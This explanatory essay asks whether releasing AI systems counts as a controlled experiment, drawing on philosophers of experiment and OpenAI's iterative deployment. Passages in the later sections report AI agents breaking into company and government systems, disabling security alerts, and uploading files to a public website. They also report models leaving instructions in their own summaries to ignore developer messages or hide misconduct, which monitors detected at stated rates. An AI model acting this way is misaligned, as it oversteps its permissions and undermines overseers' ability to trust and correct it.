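# Whether deploying AI systems can count as controlled experimentation

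## Releasing an AI system and why it is called an experiment

A modern AI system is built around a model, a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on large amounts of data while a procedure adjusts the weights to improve the output. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides who may use it. Deployment, or release in everyday language, means putting the system to use outside those tests, for some or all users. People then give it tasks that no tester chose, connect it to software the developer has never seen, and act on its output.

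Release takes several forms. In internal use, the developer's staff work with the model before anyone outside the company does. Under limited access, the developer admits only a chosen group of outside users. With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the provider's servers and customers send it requests, so the provider can still monitor, change or cut off its use. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them and change them, and the developer cannot undo the release. A model may go through more than one of these forms.

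At the end of September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). When a company with that many users replaces one model with another, it changes part of the working day for far more people than any laboratory study enrols, without fully knowing what will follow.

People call a release an experiment on society because it reaches many people while its effects are still uncertain. Whether it can be a controlled experiment is a narrower question. In a controlled experiment, such as a drug trial, someone intervenes in order to learn, and fixes or balances the other factors that could produce the result. A release might meet some parts of this definition and not others, and people who call releases experiments have seldom meant the word in this narrow sense.

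### Technology as a social experiment

A century ago, sociologists in Chicago were describing social life as a field of experiments. One of them, Albion Small, pointed out in 1921 that laboratory scientists set up their experiments, whereas sociologists usually have to take the ones that occur in society. The philosopher John Dewey similarly described policy measures as experiments. Researchers in a later American tradition wanted more rigorous experiments. In the Income Maintenance Experiments, which ran from 1968 to 1982 and tested guaranteed payments to poor households, researchers came as close as they could to a randomised trial, with a control group to show what would have happened without the money. "Social experiment" has since meant both an event that observers learn from and a trial that somebody designed.

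Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger applied the idea to engineering in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). They argued that engineers release products with only partial knowledge of how those products will behave, which puts the people affected in the position of experimental subjects. They concluded that engineers, like medical researchers, are morally required to obtain informed consent. When the affected people can't be identified individually, Martin and Schinzinger proposed spreading the relevant information widely and letting a group with similar interests and exposure consent on behalf of those affected.

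In a 1994 article that treated society as a laboratory, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer were more concerned with knowledge than with consent. They argued that because the risks of a new technology are unpredictable, research that began in the laboratory continues outside it as "real-world experiments", among people who may not know they are taking part.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has since given the idea its most developed form. He calls a technology experimental as long as people have too little operating experience with it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but very little about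 storing waste safely for ten thousand years. By this definition, a new AI model is experimental on the day of its release, whatever its developer intends, because the definition depends on what people know about the technology and not on whether anyone has set up an experiment.

Van de Poel argues that society undergoes experiments with new technology in any case, and that they should be made deliberate and responsible. This requires conditions that allow learning and conditions that protect people. Informed consent is poorly suited to protecting people from collective risks. If everyone exposed had to agree, any one person could veto a technology that benefits millions. The information a reasonable person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. Van de Poel instead uses the broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and distributing burdens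 justly.

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, a study of research on language models under real-world conditions, records two objections to calling the release of an AI system an experiment: that the label is irrelevant to the ethics of a technology, and that it stretches the concept of an experiment until it is no longer useful for analysis. The second objection has some force against van de Poel's definition. If lack of experience is enough to make something an experiment, then everything new is an experiment, and calling a chatbot one only repeats that it is new. Mollen instead examines studies that people actually carry out in schools, ministries and companies. Mollen notes that even in these studies, researchers often do without randomisation, control groups and the isolation of variables, partly because they want to avoid changing the setting.

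### Collingridge's dilemma

Much of this writing draws on a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, its makers can still change it easily, but they do not know what its social effects will be. By the time those effects are clear, firms, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Before releasing a chatbot that students will use for homework, for example, a developer can redesign it, restrict it to adults or shelve it, but can only guess how it will affect learning. Good evidence may be available some years later, but by then teachers will have rewritten their assignments, a generation of pupils will have learned to work with the tool, and rival companies will offer the same thing. The developer will still be able to alter the model but will have much less power over these other changes.

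The first of two ways to ease the dilemma is to know more at the start, through testing and forecasting. Mollen gives reasons to expect this to be of limited help with language models. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, and they can't easily reproduce the settings in which people will use a model. Some consequences, such as the automation of jobs, do not show up in even the best tests of a model. Forecasts address such consequences but are partly speculation. Mollen adds that the size of these models makes their inner workings opaque, and that larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked, although researchers dispute how far such abilities emerge from scale.

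The second way is to keep the technology changeable for longer. Karl Popper recommended piecemeal reform over wholesale reconstruction of society, the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through", and Collingridge favoured small, flexible steps with room for error. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, monitoring what it does, and using the findings to improve both the technology and the way it is introduced. People may then learn about its effects while they can still control it. This requires that the steps stay small and that someone can change course after each one.

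### An accusation and a justification

Critics of AI companies have used the word "experiment" as an accusation. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which has gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The word "experiments" appears only in the title, so the accusation has to be inferred from the rest of the letter. The signatories objected that laboratories were racing to build and deploy systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected company leaders were making decisions that belonged to everyone. They wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable.

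Strictly, the experiments in the open letter's title are training runs. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. It cited as a precedent biologists' halt to their own recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Those biologists were stopping experiments in the ordinary laboratory sense. The letter's signatories, though, worried mostly about what would happen after the finished systems were released: propaganda in the information channels, automated jobs, and a loss of human control.

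Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that deploying generative AI is an experiment on the public without checks comparable to those in medicine. Medicine adopted the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 after researchers had abused their subjects. Taylor says the results of the AI experiment already include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that do not exist. Taylor also describes an obstacle to controlling the experiment. Regulators often speak of a "sandbox", a bounded space for trying out new products under supervision, but companies have built generative AI into the base layers of software that people can hardly avoid, so it is no longer clear what would separate a sandbox from the rest of the world.

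OpenAI bases its case for release on the same lack of knowledge. It calls its strategy "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what happens, and using what it learns on the next, stronger one. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights the company was nervous about publishing. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things it has worked out.

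OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the clearest version of this reasoning, contrasting two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only rehearse for that moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI holds the second view. The choice between these views matters because a lesson from one model protects the users of the next only where the two models are alike in the relevant respects.

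OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argued for a "tight feedback loop" and also for giving people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. Only the first benefit, learning from use, needs anything like an experiment. A release might help schools and legislatures get used to a technology without giving its developer reliable evidence about cause and effect, and a small trial might provide that evidence without helping institutions adapt.

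OpenAI's best recent example of that learning came from giving some staff monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The episode had several features of an experiment, including a small group of users and the power to stop, but a release to a billion people has fewer of them.

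Altman restated the position on 18 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents, models that act on a computer without step-by-step instruction, had broken into several companies and government systems. He described the break-ins as lessons in a learning process and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *New York Times*. OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

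The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Altman wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI this capable, in a post that The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* reproduces, and the signatories of 2023 could have written the same sentence. But the signatories want confidence before powerful systems, while Altman replies that much of that confidence can only come from use. If he is right, it matters a great deal how much people can learn from a release.

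### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that releases are risky and new but still deny that they are the kind of experiment that yields knowledge. The numbered steps below set out the argument.

1. A controlled experiment requires an experimenter who controls the conditions of the intervention and has the power to stop it.
2. Nobody controls the initial conditions of a release, that is, the state of the system and its surroundings when people begin to use it.
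3. The effects of a release are partly irreversible.
4. So a release is not a controlled experiment.
5. So a release teaches little.

Premise (1) leaves open how much control is enough, a question the philosopher Peter Kroes has discussed in connection with experiments on technology in society. Premise (2) is consistent with the developer choosing the weights, the safeguards and the release date. The developer does not choose what users already believe, which rival products they are using at the same time, or what their employers and governments are doing that month. Premise (3) covers effects that outlast the system, such as a job that a firm has abolished or a false story that readers still believe. It connects with (1) only if the power to stop an experiment includes some power over its after-effects, because a company may be able to switch a model off but not restore what was there before.

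Step (5) does not follow from (4) alone, because people might learn a lot from a release even if it is not a controlled experiment. The sceptic needs a further premise, such as that only controlled experiments teach much, or that without control nobody can separate the effects of a release from those of other events. Small's sociologists would have rejected the first premise, since they expected to learn from experiments they had not arranged. The missing premise matters to the dispute over AI because OpenAI could accept (4), give up the word "experiment", and still keep its case for iterative deployment, so long as (5) is false. Taylor's charge still holds even if both (4) and (5) are true, since people who undergo an uncontrolled experiment have, if anything, more to complain of when nobody learns anything from it.

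## What makes something a controlled experiment

In 1993 Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and in 1995 to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority called the change an experiment. Drivers went faster and more of them died. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, objects that the ministry had no study design, no principles for evaluating the result and no agreed point at which to stop. Doctors had asked for the sort of ethical review that medical experiments on people go through, but did not get it.

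A sceptic about AI releases might complain that they are called experiments but lack what the word stands for. Judging that complaint requires knowing what an experiment is. The word comes from a Latin verb for trying something out, and for centuries it covered almost any appeal to experience. Some of David Hume's "experiments" are records of everyday life in which he did not intervene. The English polymath John Herschel made the modern distinction between observation and experiment in 1831. An observer notices facts as they occur, whereas an experimenter sets causes to work "over which we have control" and varies them on purpose.

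Hansson keeps Herschel's distinction and adds a requirement of repeatability. An experimenter intervenes on an object of study with a set-up that makes the outcome at least partly predictable. The experimenter may have no idea beforehand what the outcome will be, but the set-up must determine some of it, because a result that differed every time would not be evidence of a regularity.

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter also has to fix or balance the other factors that could produce the result. A chemist who wants to know whether light speeds up a reaction can fix them by running the reaction once in the dark and once under a lamp, with the same ingredients at the same temperature. A medical researcher cannot give every patient the same age, diet and genes, but can assign the drug at random, so that these differences tend to even out between the two groups as the groups grow. Fixing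 and balancing both count as control, although the medical researcher may not know what the other factors are.

### What the experimenter controls

In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015) describes what physicists and social scientists alike expect of an experiment, which he calls the traditional control paradigm. In one of his examples, an engineer loads a beam until it buckles. The engineer controls the experimental system, which is the thing under study as distinct from its surroundings, by choosing the beam's grade of steel, length and thickness. The engineer also controls the conditions by clamping the ends, adding the load at a steady rate and keeping vibrations away. Finally, the engineer decides when to start and stop the experiment.

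Kroes holds that an experimenter's control never extends to the outcome, since someone who could fix the outcome would have no reason to run the experiment. An engineer testing a slender column, for example, does not control the load at which it buckles. Textbook theory predicts that halving the column's length will quadruple that load, but the engineer still has to test the shorter column to find out whether it does. This answers a common objection to calling AI releases experiments, which is that a developer cannot control what its model will do among the public. That lack of control may be a good reason not to release the model, but to show that the release is not a controlled experiment, critics need to show that the developer lacks control over what it is testing or over the conditions of the test.

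Control over the system also ends once the experiment begins. If the engineer welds a brace to the beam halfway through, the first experiment is over and another has started. This is a problem for what the political scientist Christopher Ansell calls a design experiment, in which practitioners try something in a messy setting and refine it as they go. Kroes thinks this may be a more fruitful model for new technology than the laboratory, but doubts that it is an experiment. When people redesign something while testing it, it is no longer clear what they are learning, or about what. A chatbot that its developer patches every few weeks has this problem, because users' complaints in June and their satisfaction in September may concern two different systems with the same name.

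Experimenters control conditions in several ways. A physicist may put a system in a chosen starting state and then isolate it from its surroundings. A chemist may set one quantity, such as temperature, and measure another. A social scientist often compares people who get an intervention with people who do not, and has to assume that the groups differ only by chance at the start and that their circumstances during the study differ only in the intervention. If both assumptions hold, the difference in outcomes between the groups is the effect of the intervention. This reasoning is a statistical version of John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill reasoned that if two cases share every circumstance but one, and the phenomenon occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is the cause or part of it.

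Being able to stop an experiment does not mean being able to undo its effects. A buckled beam stays bent after the engineer removes the load, but the test is still an experiment. Kroes therefore does not require that the experimenter be able to put things back as they were, which weakens any argument that something is not an experiment simply because its effects last. An experimenter can also lose the power to stop. The psychologists who ran the Stanford prison experiment kept control of it even though it had gone badly, and ended it early for moral reasons. The operators who ran the 1986 test at Chernobyl lost control because the reactor's behaviour overwhelmed their means of shutting it down.

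In a controlled experiment, the experimenter controls the system and its surroundings from outside, and Kroes doubts that anyone introducing a technology into society can do this. He grants that full control is an ideal that even physicists fall short of. Some interference gets into their laboratories, and they allow for it when they interpret the result. Agricultural researchers deliberately give up control because they want to know how wheat grows on farms, but they still have to make sure that nobody waters the test plots more than a farmer would. Even if nobody is controlling an environment, it may still be possible to control it, or at least measure it.

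The sceptic's premise that the experimenter must control the conditions therefore cannot mean complete control, because hardly anything would then count as a controlled experiment. Kroes doesn't specify how much control is needed, but asks whether an identifiable experimenter can still intervene and whether it is still clear what counts as an intervention. A field researcher who can't control the weather easily passes this test.

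### Who intervenes and who controls

Intervention and control can come from different sources. Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, classifies research by whether each came from a scientist or from the world. Kroes reproduces her table, which is simplified below.

| | Nature or society supplies the control | A scientist supplies the control |
|---|---|---|
| **Nature or society intervenes** | Nature's or society's experiment | Natural experiment |
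| **A scientist intervenes** | Field experiment | Laboratory experiment |

The bottom row covers laboratory experiments, in which the scientist does both jobs, and field experiments, in which the scientist intervenes but designs the study to fit the world as it is. The two names in the top row sound alike but refer to different things. Morgan (2013), in *Nature's experiments and natural experiments in the social sciences*, reserves "society's experiment" for an event whose circumstances are already controlled enough for a scholar to analyse it directly. In a natural experiment, the scholar has to reconstruct an event that has already happened, fitting it into the form of a field study or randomised trial.

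*Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2015) reviews Morgan's account of how natural or social circumstances can supply control. An earthquake may be so powerful that every other cause is negligible. An island may be so isolated that other causes are absent, which is how Darwin could use the Galápagos. An unusual event may occur in a stable setting, so that the other causes stay as they were. Or social arrangements that have nothing to do with research may hold both the event and its setting steady. Morgan's own example is a 1943 radio marathon in which the singer Kate Smith urged Americans to buy war bonds. Sales jumped, and the sociologist Robert Merton studied the whole episode to understand how mass persuasion works, without a single hypothesis to test.

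For a natural experiment, the scholar needs more. Something must divide people into two groups, and the scholar must argue that the division was random or as good as random. Crasnow's main case is Susan Hyde's study of the 2003 election in Armenia, which used the presence of international observers to estimate their effect on fraud. But Crasnow classes natural experiments as observational studies, called "experiments" only because they resemble them, and holds that a closer resemblance makes for better evidence. The scientist's "control" in the top right of the table is limited to choosing what to compare after everything has happened, when the scientist can no longer fix or stop anything.

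A product launch is hard to place in the table because it is unclear whether the company counts as the scientist. A company that launches in order to learn, and designs the launch accordingly, is running a field experiment. If the aim is to sell, outside researchers may later treat the launch as one of society's experiments, or find a comparison in it that makes it a natural experiment. Kroes goes further, saying that introducing a new socio-technical system, which includes people and rules as well as hardware, fits none of the four places because neither "control" nor "intervention" keeps its usual meaning there.

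### Experiments without control

According to Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, van de Poel drops control from the definition of an experiment and requires only an intervention that brings about the phenomenon under investigation and learning as one of the aims. A social experiment in this sense is carried out in society, on society and by society, so it doesn't need a single experimenter.

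This definition is stricter in one way than van de Poel's notion of an experimental technology, which depends only on how little experience people have with the technology. If a company releases a new chatbot only to earn revenue, the chatbot is an experimental technology, but its release is not an experiment under the two conditions because nobody is trying to learn from it. At most, the release is what van de Poel calls a de facto experiment.

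The sociologist Matthias Gross similarly suggests, in *Real world 'experiments' are a much needed link between scientists and society*, that an experiment in society might be a cautiously observed venture into the unknown, which people arrange to produce surprises and learn from them. A single surprise is enough for this definition, but Hansson would want to know whether the same set-up would produce it again.

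Schiaffonati accepts van de Poel's two conditions but wants to restore control as a requirement, because she thinks it separates experiments from other kinds of inquiry. She quotes the philosopher Hans Radder, who argues that successful experiments need some stability and reproducibility, which requires some control over the system and its environment and some discipline among the people involved. Without that requirement, she fears, social experiments would be going on all the time, whether or not anyone was aware of them.

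Radder's point is about what *successful* experiments need, so it does not quite support Schiaffonati's requirement that all experiments have control. An experiment that fails for lack of control may still be an experiment, just as a badly run trial is still a trial. Radder does support the claim that, without some control, people who intervene and watch will struggle to learn what produced the result. Schiaffonati also loosens the control requirement after restoring it, by letting some of the control come after a technology is in use.

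The two sides disagree less than their argument over the word "experiment" suggests. Van de Poel explicitly allows for *uncontrolled* experiments, so he could agree with Kroes that most launches of new technology are uncontrolled and still call them experiments. A sceptic who says only that AI releases aren't *controlled* experiments doesn't disagree with van de Poel. The disagreement begins when someone infers from the lack of control that nothing valuable is happening, or when a company claims the credibility of an experiment for an intervention that lacks the control on which that credibility is based.

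### Knowing how things work and knowing what works

The kind of control an experiment needs also depends on its purpose. Hansson distinguishes epistemic experiments, which are meant to tell us how the world works, from directly action-guiding ones, which test a means to a practical end. A physicist smashes particles together only to see what happens, whereas researchers testing a painkiller are looking for pain relief, which patients want. For an experiment to be action-guiding, Hansson says, the outcome it looks for must be a goal that people have, and the intervention must be something they might do outside the experiment to achieve it.

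Experiments of this practical kind are much older than science. The Mende people of Sierra Leone have a word, *hungoo*, for trials such as planting two kinds of seed in adjacent rows and comparing the harvests. To find out whether doing X achieves Y, an experimenter does X and sees whether Y occurs. If Y might have occurred anyway, the experimenter does X in some cases but not in similar ones, and compares the results. In the eleventh century, the Chinese polymath Su Song proposed to test ginseng by having two people run, one with ginseng and one without, and seeing who got out of breath first. His test included a comparison, but with only two runners, the result could have been due to one being fitter.

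An action-guiding experiment depends little on theory. A competent trial that finds no effect counts against a drug, whatever anyone believes about its chemistry. That makes the category attractive for AI, where developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does but can still test whether a new safeguard reduces the number of dangerous answers. The same experiment can be both action-guiding and epistemic, and Hansson admits that the distinction is strictly between ways of interpreting experiments. Loading a beam is action-guiding for a builder who wants to know whether it will hold a roof, and epistemic for a physicist who is checking a theory of buckling.

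The characteristic weakness of action-guiding experiments is that the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, which Hansson calls unrealism. For example, specialists who try a treatment on carefully selected patients may not learn how well it will work in general practice. A public release is highly realistic because it takes place under the conditions of use, but everything else that affects people's lives is then present too. Some of these other factors can create misleading patterns, and Hansson calls them confounders. In his example, children who wear cheap clothes get worse grades, but their families' income explains the pattern. Similarly, if a school adopted a chatbot in the year it got a new head teacher and its results improved, no one could tell from the improvement alone which of the two had helped.

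Computer scientists have never fully agreed on what counts as an experiment. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, wrote that every new machine is an experiment because building it poses a question to nature. Four years later Peter Denning, another computer scientist, replied in effect that building a system to see what happens is not science, and asked his colleagues to test clear hypotheses. The historian of computing Matti Tedre has since found five uses of "experiment" in the field, which Schiaffonati summarises.

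- A *feasibility experiment* demonstrates that a technology can work at all, as when a developer shows an agent booking a flight.
- A *trial experiment* evaluates some aspects of a system against measures that the researchers chose beforehand. Most safety tests before release are of this kind.
- A *field experiment* does the same outside the laboratory. A hospital might pilot a model that drafts doctors' letters.
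- A *comparison experiment* looks for the best of several solutions to a problem, like a table that ranks models by their scores on a benchmark.
- A *controlled experiment* comes closest to the traditional idea, and researchers use it in order to generalise and predict.

Tedre described how people use the word, without claiming that they should use it that way. Schiaffonati shows how much practice varies even within computing. More than a fifth of the fifty most cited papers over a decade in one software engineering journal reported some form of controlled experiment. One team repeated an earlier study of software design, replacing its 29 volunteers from a single organisation with 44 paid professionals from several companies. However, a review of ten years of papers on autonomous mobile robots from a leading conference found no controlled experiments. Schiaffonati thinks the field's immaturity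 only partly explains this. A robot that has to find its way around people and unfamiliar obstacles meets situations that its designers could not list in advance.

### Five cases

The differences between the definitions are clearer when we apply them to the same five cases below. Two of these cases need a brief introduction. In a website A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a page and compares what they do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its first chatbot for the general public, in November 2022 as a free research preview and asked users for feedback.

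| Case | Kroes: control from outside? | Place in Morgan's table | Van de Poel: intervention and aim to learn? | Hansson: intervention with a repeatable set-up? | Closest of Tedre's uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop trial | Yes, though weather varies | Field experiment | Yes | Yes, action-guiding | Field or comparison; controlled if the plots are randomised |
| Supernova | No | Nature's experiment | No, nobody intervened | No, observation | None |
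| Beam loaded until it buckles | Yes | Laboratory experiment | Yes | Yes, for either purpose | Trial |
| Website A/B test | Yes, for the page and who sees it | Field experiment | Yes | Yes, action-guiding | Controlled |
| Launch of ChatGPT | No; OpenAI controlled the model and the date but few of the conditions | Disputed: field experiment, society's experiment or none | Yes | Doubtful | Feasibility, perhaps field |

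Everyone accepts the crop trial, the beam and the A/B test as experiments. The supernova is an experiment only in Morgan's broad sense, which includes events that scientists wait for nature to produce. Astronomers still have to control their instruments, as Kroes notes, but they don't control the star or the conditions under which it explodes.

Only the launch of ChatGPT causes real disagreement. OpenAI intervened and wanted to learn, which is all van de Poel requires. It also chose the model and could have switched it off. But it had little control over the conditions in which people used the model, and it had not held back a random group of would-be users for comparison. It could have repeated narrow tests of the model's answers, such as giving the same model the same prompts and counting the refusals, but it could not have repeated the public's first introduction to ChatGPT. For studying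 ChatGPT's effects on schools or office work, the launch therefore looks more like the Israeli speed limit than a crop trial.

An A/B test and a product launch both reach the public in ordinary life, and both may come from the same company. The A/B test is a controlled experiment because chance decides who gets which version and the company can compare the groups. Size and novelty don't change this, so a test of a completely new feature on ten million people still qualifies. A launch to a thousand volunteers is not a controlled experiment if there is nobody to compare them with.

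Under Van de Poel's definition, whether a deployment counts as an experiment also depends on motive. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots, one to study the results and the other to make money. Only the first release meets both of his conditions for an experiment, although users of both chatbots face the same risks. This is awkward if the term is meant to protect people, and it is a reason to ask whether protection should depend on calling something an experiment.

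### Whether the label matters

In 2011, van de Poel described nuclear energy as a social experiment. Two years later, the philosopher Martin Peterson replied that new technologies should not be treated that way. Van de Poel (2013), in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*, describes the objection as seemingly straightforward. In his account, it is that the proposal replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with a new one. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press' summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, words the new question as whether the technology is "an ethically acceptable social experiment".

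Asking whether a technology is an acceptable experiment, instead of whether it is acceptable, helps only if the new question is easier to answer or better. At first sight it is neither. Deciding whether nuclear power is an acceptable experiment seems to require the same estimates of accidents and waste that made it hard to decide whether nuclear power is acceptable. There is also little experience to draw on. According to the Oxford University Press summary, the United States formally assessed technologies before their introduction between 1972 and 1995, but no institution has yet tried treating them as continuing experiments instead.

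Van de Poel's best answer is the set of sixteen conditions he has since proposed for a responsible experiment. They require, among other things, that someone monitor the effects, that people be able to stop the experiment, that they contain possible harm as far as they reasonably can, that they scale up gradually, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those exposed be able to withdraw. An official could check many of these on the day of a launch without forecasting everything the technology will do. Even the condition about benefits requires only that it be reasonable to expect some, because nobody can yet weigh all the benefits and harms of a new technology. Answering the new question therefore does take different information from answering the old one, and that information is easier to get.

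Several of these conditions bring back the control that van de Poel left out of his definition, since monitoring, stopping, containing and scaling up are all things an experimenter does. Van de Poel and Kroes disagree about whether an intervention without these steps is an experiment, but van de Poel agrees that it would be a poor experiment.

Still, a regulator could impose all sixteen conditions on a chatbot or a reactor without calling its use an experiment, just as drug regulators monitor medicines that have long been on the market. Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, returned to the dispute and criticised three possible motivations for the idea. He seems to be largely right about the ethics, since the conditions protect people whether or not the use of a technology is called an experiment, though the word may help persuade people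 that the conditions are needed.

The label "experiment" matters more when someone draws a conclusion from it, as Martin and Schinzinger did in deriving a duty of informed consent. Kroes warns against drawing that conclusion by analogy. Researchers developed the rule of informed consent for studies in which an experimenter controls the set-up from outside. If releasing a technology is a different kind of activity, one cannot assume that the rule applies to it just because it is also called an experiment.

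That warning is about an inference, and it leaves open whether the public's consent is needed. People want a say in what others do to them, whether or not the study is well designed. But researchers' control over who takes part affects whether they can ask for consent. A medical researcher who decides who joins a trial can ask each participant, while a city that tests mood-altering lights on a street full of bars has no list of the people it affects, and passers-by can refuse only by taking another route. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, uses such cases, along with self-driving cars on public roads and A/B tests on social media, to argue that researchers cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in real-world studies without severely altering the research. Mollen still calls for independent oversight and for ethical rules made for such research, rather than a copy of the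 laboratory's rules.

Asking for consent can also spoil the experiment. Kroes observes that in social science studies, people who know an experimenter is watching may behave differently, in ways the experimenter cannot control. If a shop told its customers it was testing two prices, it would learn how people behave when they know about the test. The A/B test is the best controlled of the cases that involve people, and its subjects usually don't know they are in it. The first users of ChatGPT knew they were trying something new and had chosen to sign up, but their teachers and employers had made no such choice.

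## Starting conditions that nobody sets

The sceptic's second premise is that nobody controls the initial conditions of a release. The developer controls some of them, such as the model, the safeguards, the release date and the instructions given to the model before every conversation. An engineer testing a beam also controls only a few conditions, but the test is still sound because few other conditions could affect when the beam buckles. The premise therefore supports the sceptic's case only if the conditions a developer doesn't control could change what happens after a release.

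### What a release leaves open

The developer of a general chatbot does not know whether the next user is a nurse or a fraudster, and the model will behave differently with each because their requests will differ. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists changing users, tasks and settings among the difficulties of comparing models by observing them in use. OpenAI adds that findings from its own staff, who use the models for research, may not hold elsewhere. In one case, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. Few people writing a safety test would have thought to include such a request.

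A model that can operate software also encounters whatever tools its customers have connected, and sometimes other AI agents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, summarises six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, several agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files because someone had set up the file system wrongly, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website where the other agents could download it.

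Earlier releases have also changed the conditions in which new models are released. Most of ChatGPT's first users in 2022 had never talked to such a system. People who try a new model today have habits and expectations from older ones, and their teachers and employers have made rules about using AI. If users complain less about the new model than they did about ChatGPT in its first month, the model may be better, or the users may have learned what not to ask.

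Developers also revise models, instructions and safeguards while people are using them, which for Kroes ends one experiment and begins another. On long tasks the model can write part of its own starting state, because it summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions unrelated to its task, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI called this extremely rare. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes left itself instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI's monitors detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from its training, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra.

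A developer can also be wrong about which conditions it has set. Anthropic uses filters to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anyone who used those conversations to study how people behave with a filtered model would have been studying an unfiltered one, with fewer records that could reveal the mistake.

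Premise (2) is therefore true of releases as companies now conduct them. A company could shorten the list by admitting only certain users, freezing the model for a month and checking its settings more carefully. Kroes makes the stronger claim that when the thing under test is a socio-technical system, one that depends on people and rules as well as hardware, the usual idea of controlling it stops making sense. His three arguments concern boundaries, insiders and emergence.

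### Where the system ends

Kroes uses the electricity supply as an example of a socio-technical system, which needs laws, billing and insurance as well as cables. His argument about the system's boundary has four steps.

1. To control an experiment, someone must be able to say what belongs to the experimental system and what belongs to its environment.
2. If its function is what holds a socio-technical system together, everything that matters to that function belongs to the system.
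3. People disagree about the function, so they may also disagree about where the system ends.
4. Wherever they draw the line, people and institutions will be inside it, and nobody can control these in the way an engineer controls steel.

When a school gives its pupils a chatbot, the developer may think its function is to answer questions, the pupils may think it is to finish homework, and the head teacher may think it is to raise exam results. The developer would then define the system as a model and an app, while the head teacher would also include the teachers, the timetable and the exam. The smaller system might work well even if the larger one works badly.

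But people can disagree about what a system is for and still agree on what a study should measure. Patients, cardiologists and insurers may disagree about the purpose of a heart clinic, but they can all interpret a trial that counts deaths. A researcher in the school could likewise decide beforehand to measure how well pupils do on a test without the chatbot. The head teacher might object to this choice of question, but that would not make the answer unreliable. Steps (2) and (3) show that the boundary depends on someone's purposes, as many boundaries in medicine do.

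The problem is harder when the intervention changes the surroundings in which researchers measure its effects. In *Put to the Test*, the sociologists Marres and Stark (2020) argue that tests used to happen inside social environments, whereas today's tests directly and deliberately modify those environments. They conclude that the new tests fit the logic of neither the field test nor the controlled experiment. This is too sweeping, since they count randomised controlled trials among today's tests. But it does apply if the school responds to the chatbot by rewriting its exams. The exams were the measuring instrument, so results from before and after the change are no longer on the same scale.

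### No position outside

Kroes's reasons for doubting that anyone can control a socio-technical system from outside run as follows.

1. Some of the system's parts are people doing operators' jobs.
2. An organisation can give them protocols or arrange their workplace to encourage certain behaviour, but they can still go on strike, or refuse on moral grounds to follow a protocol.
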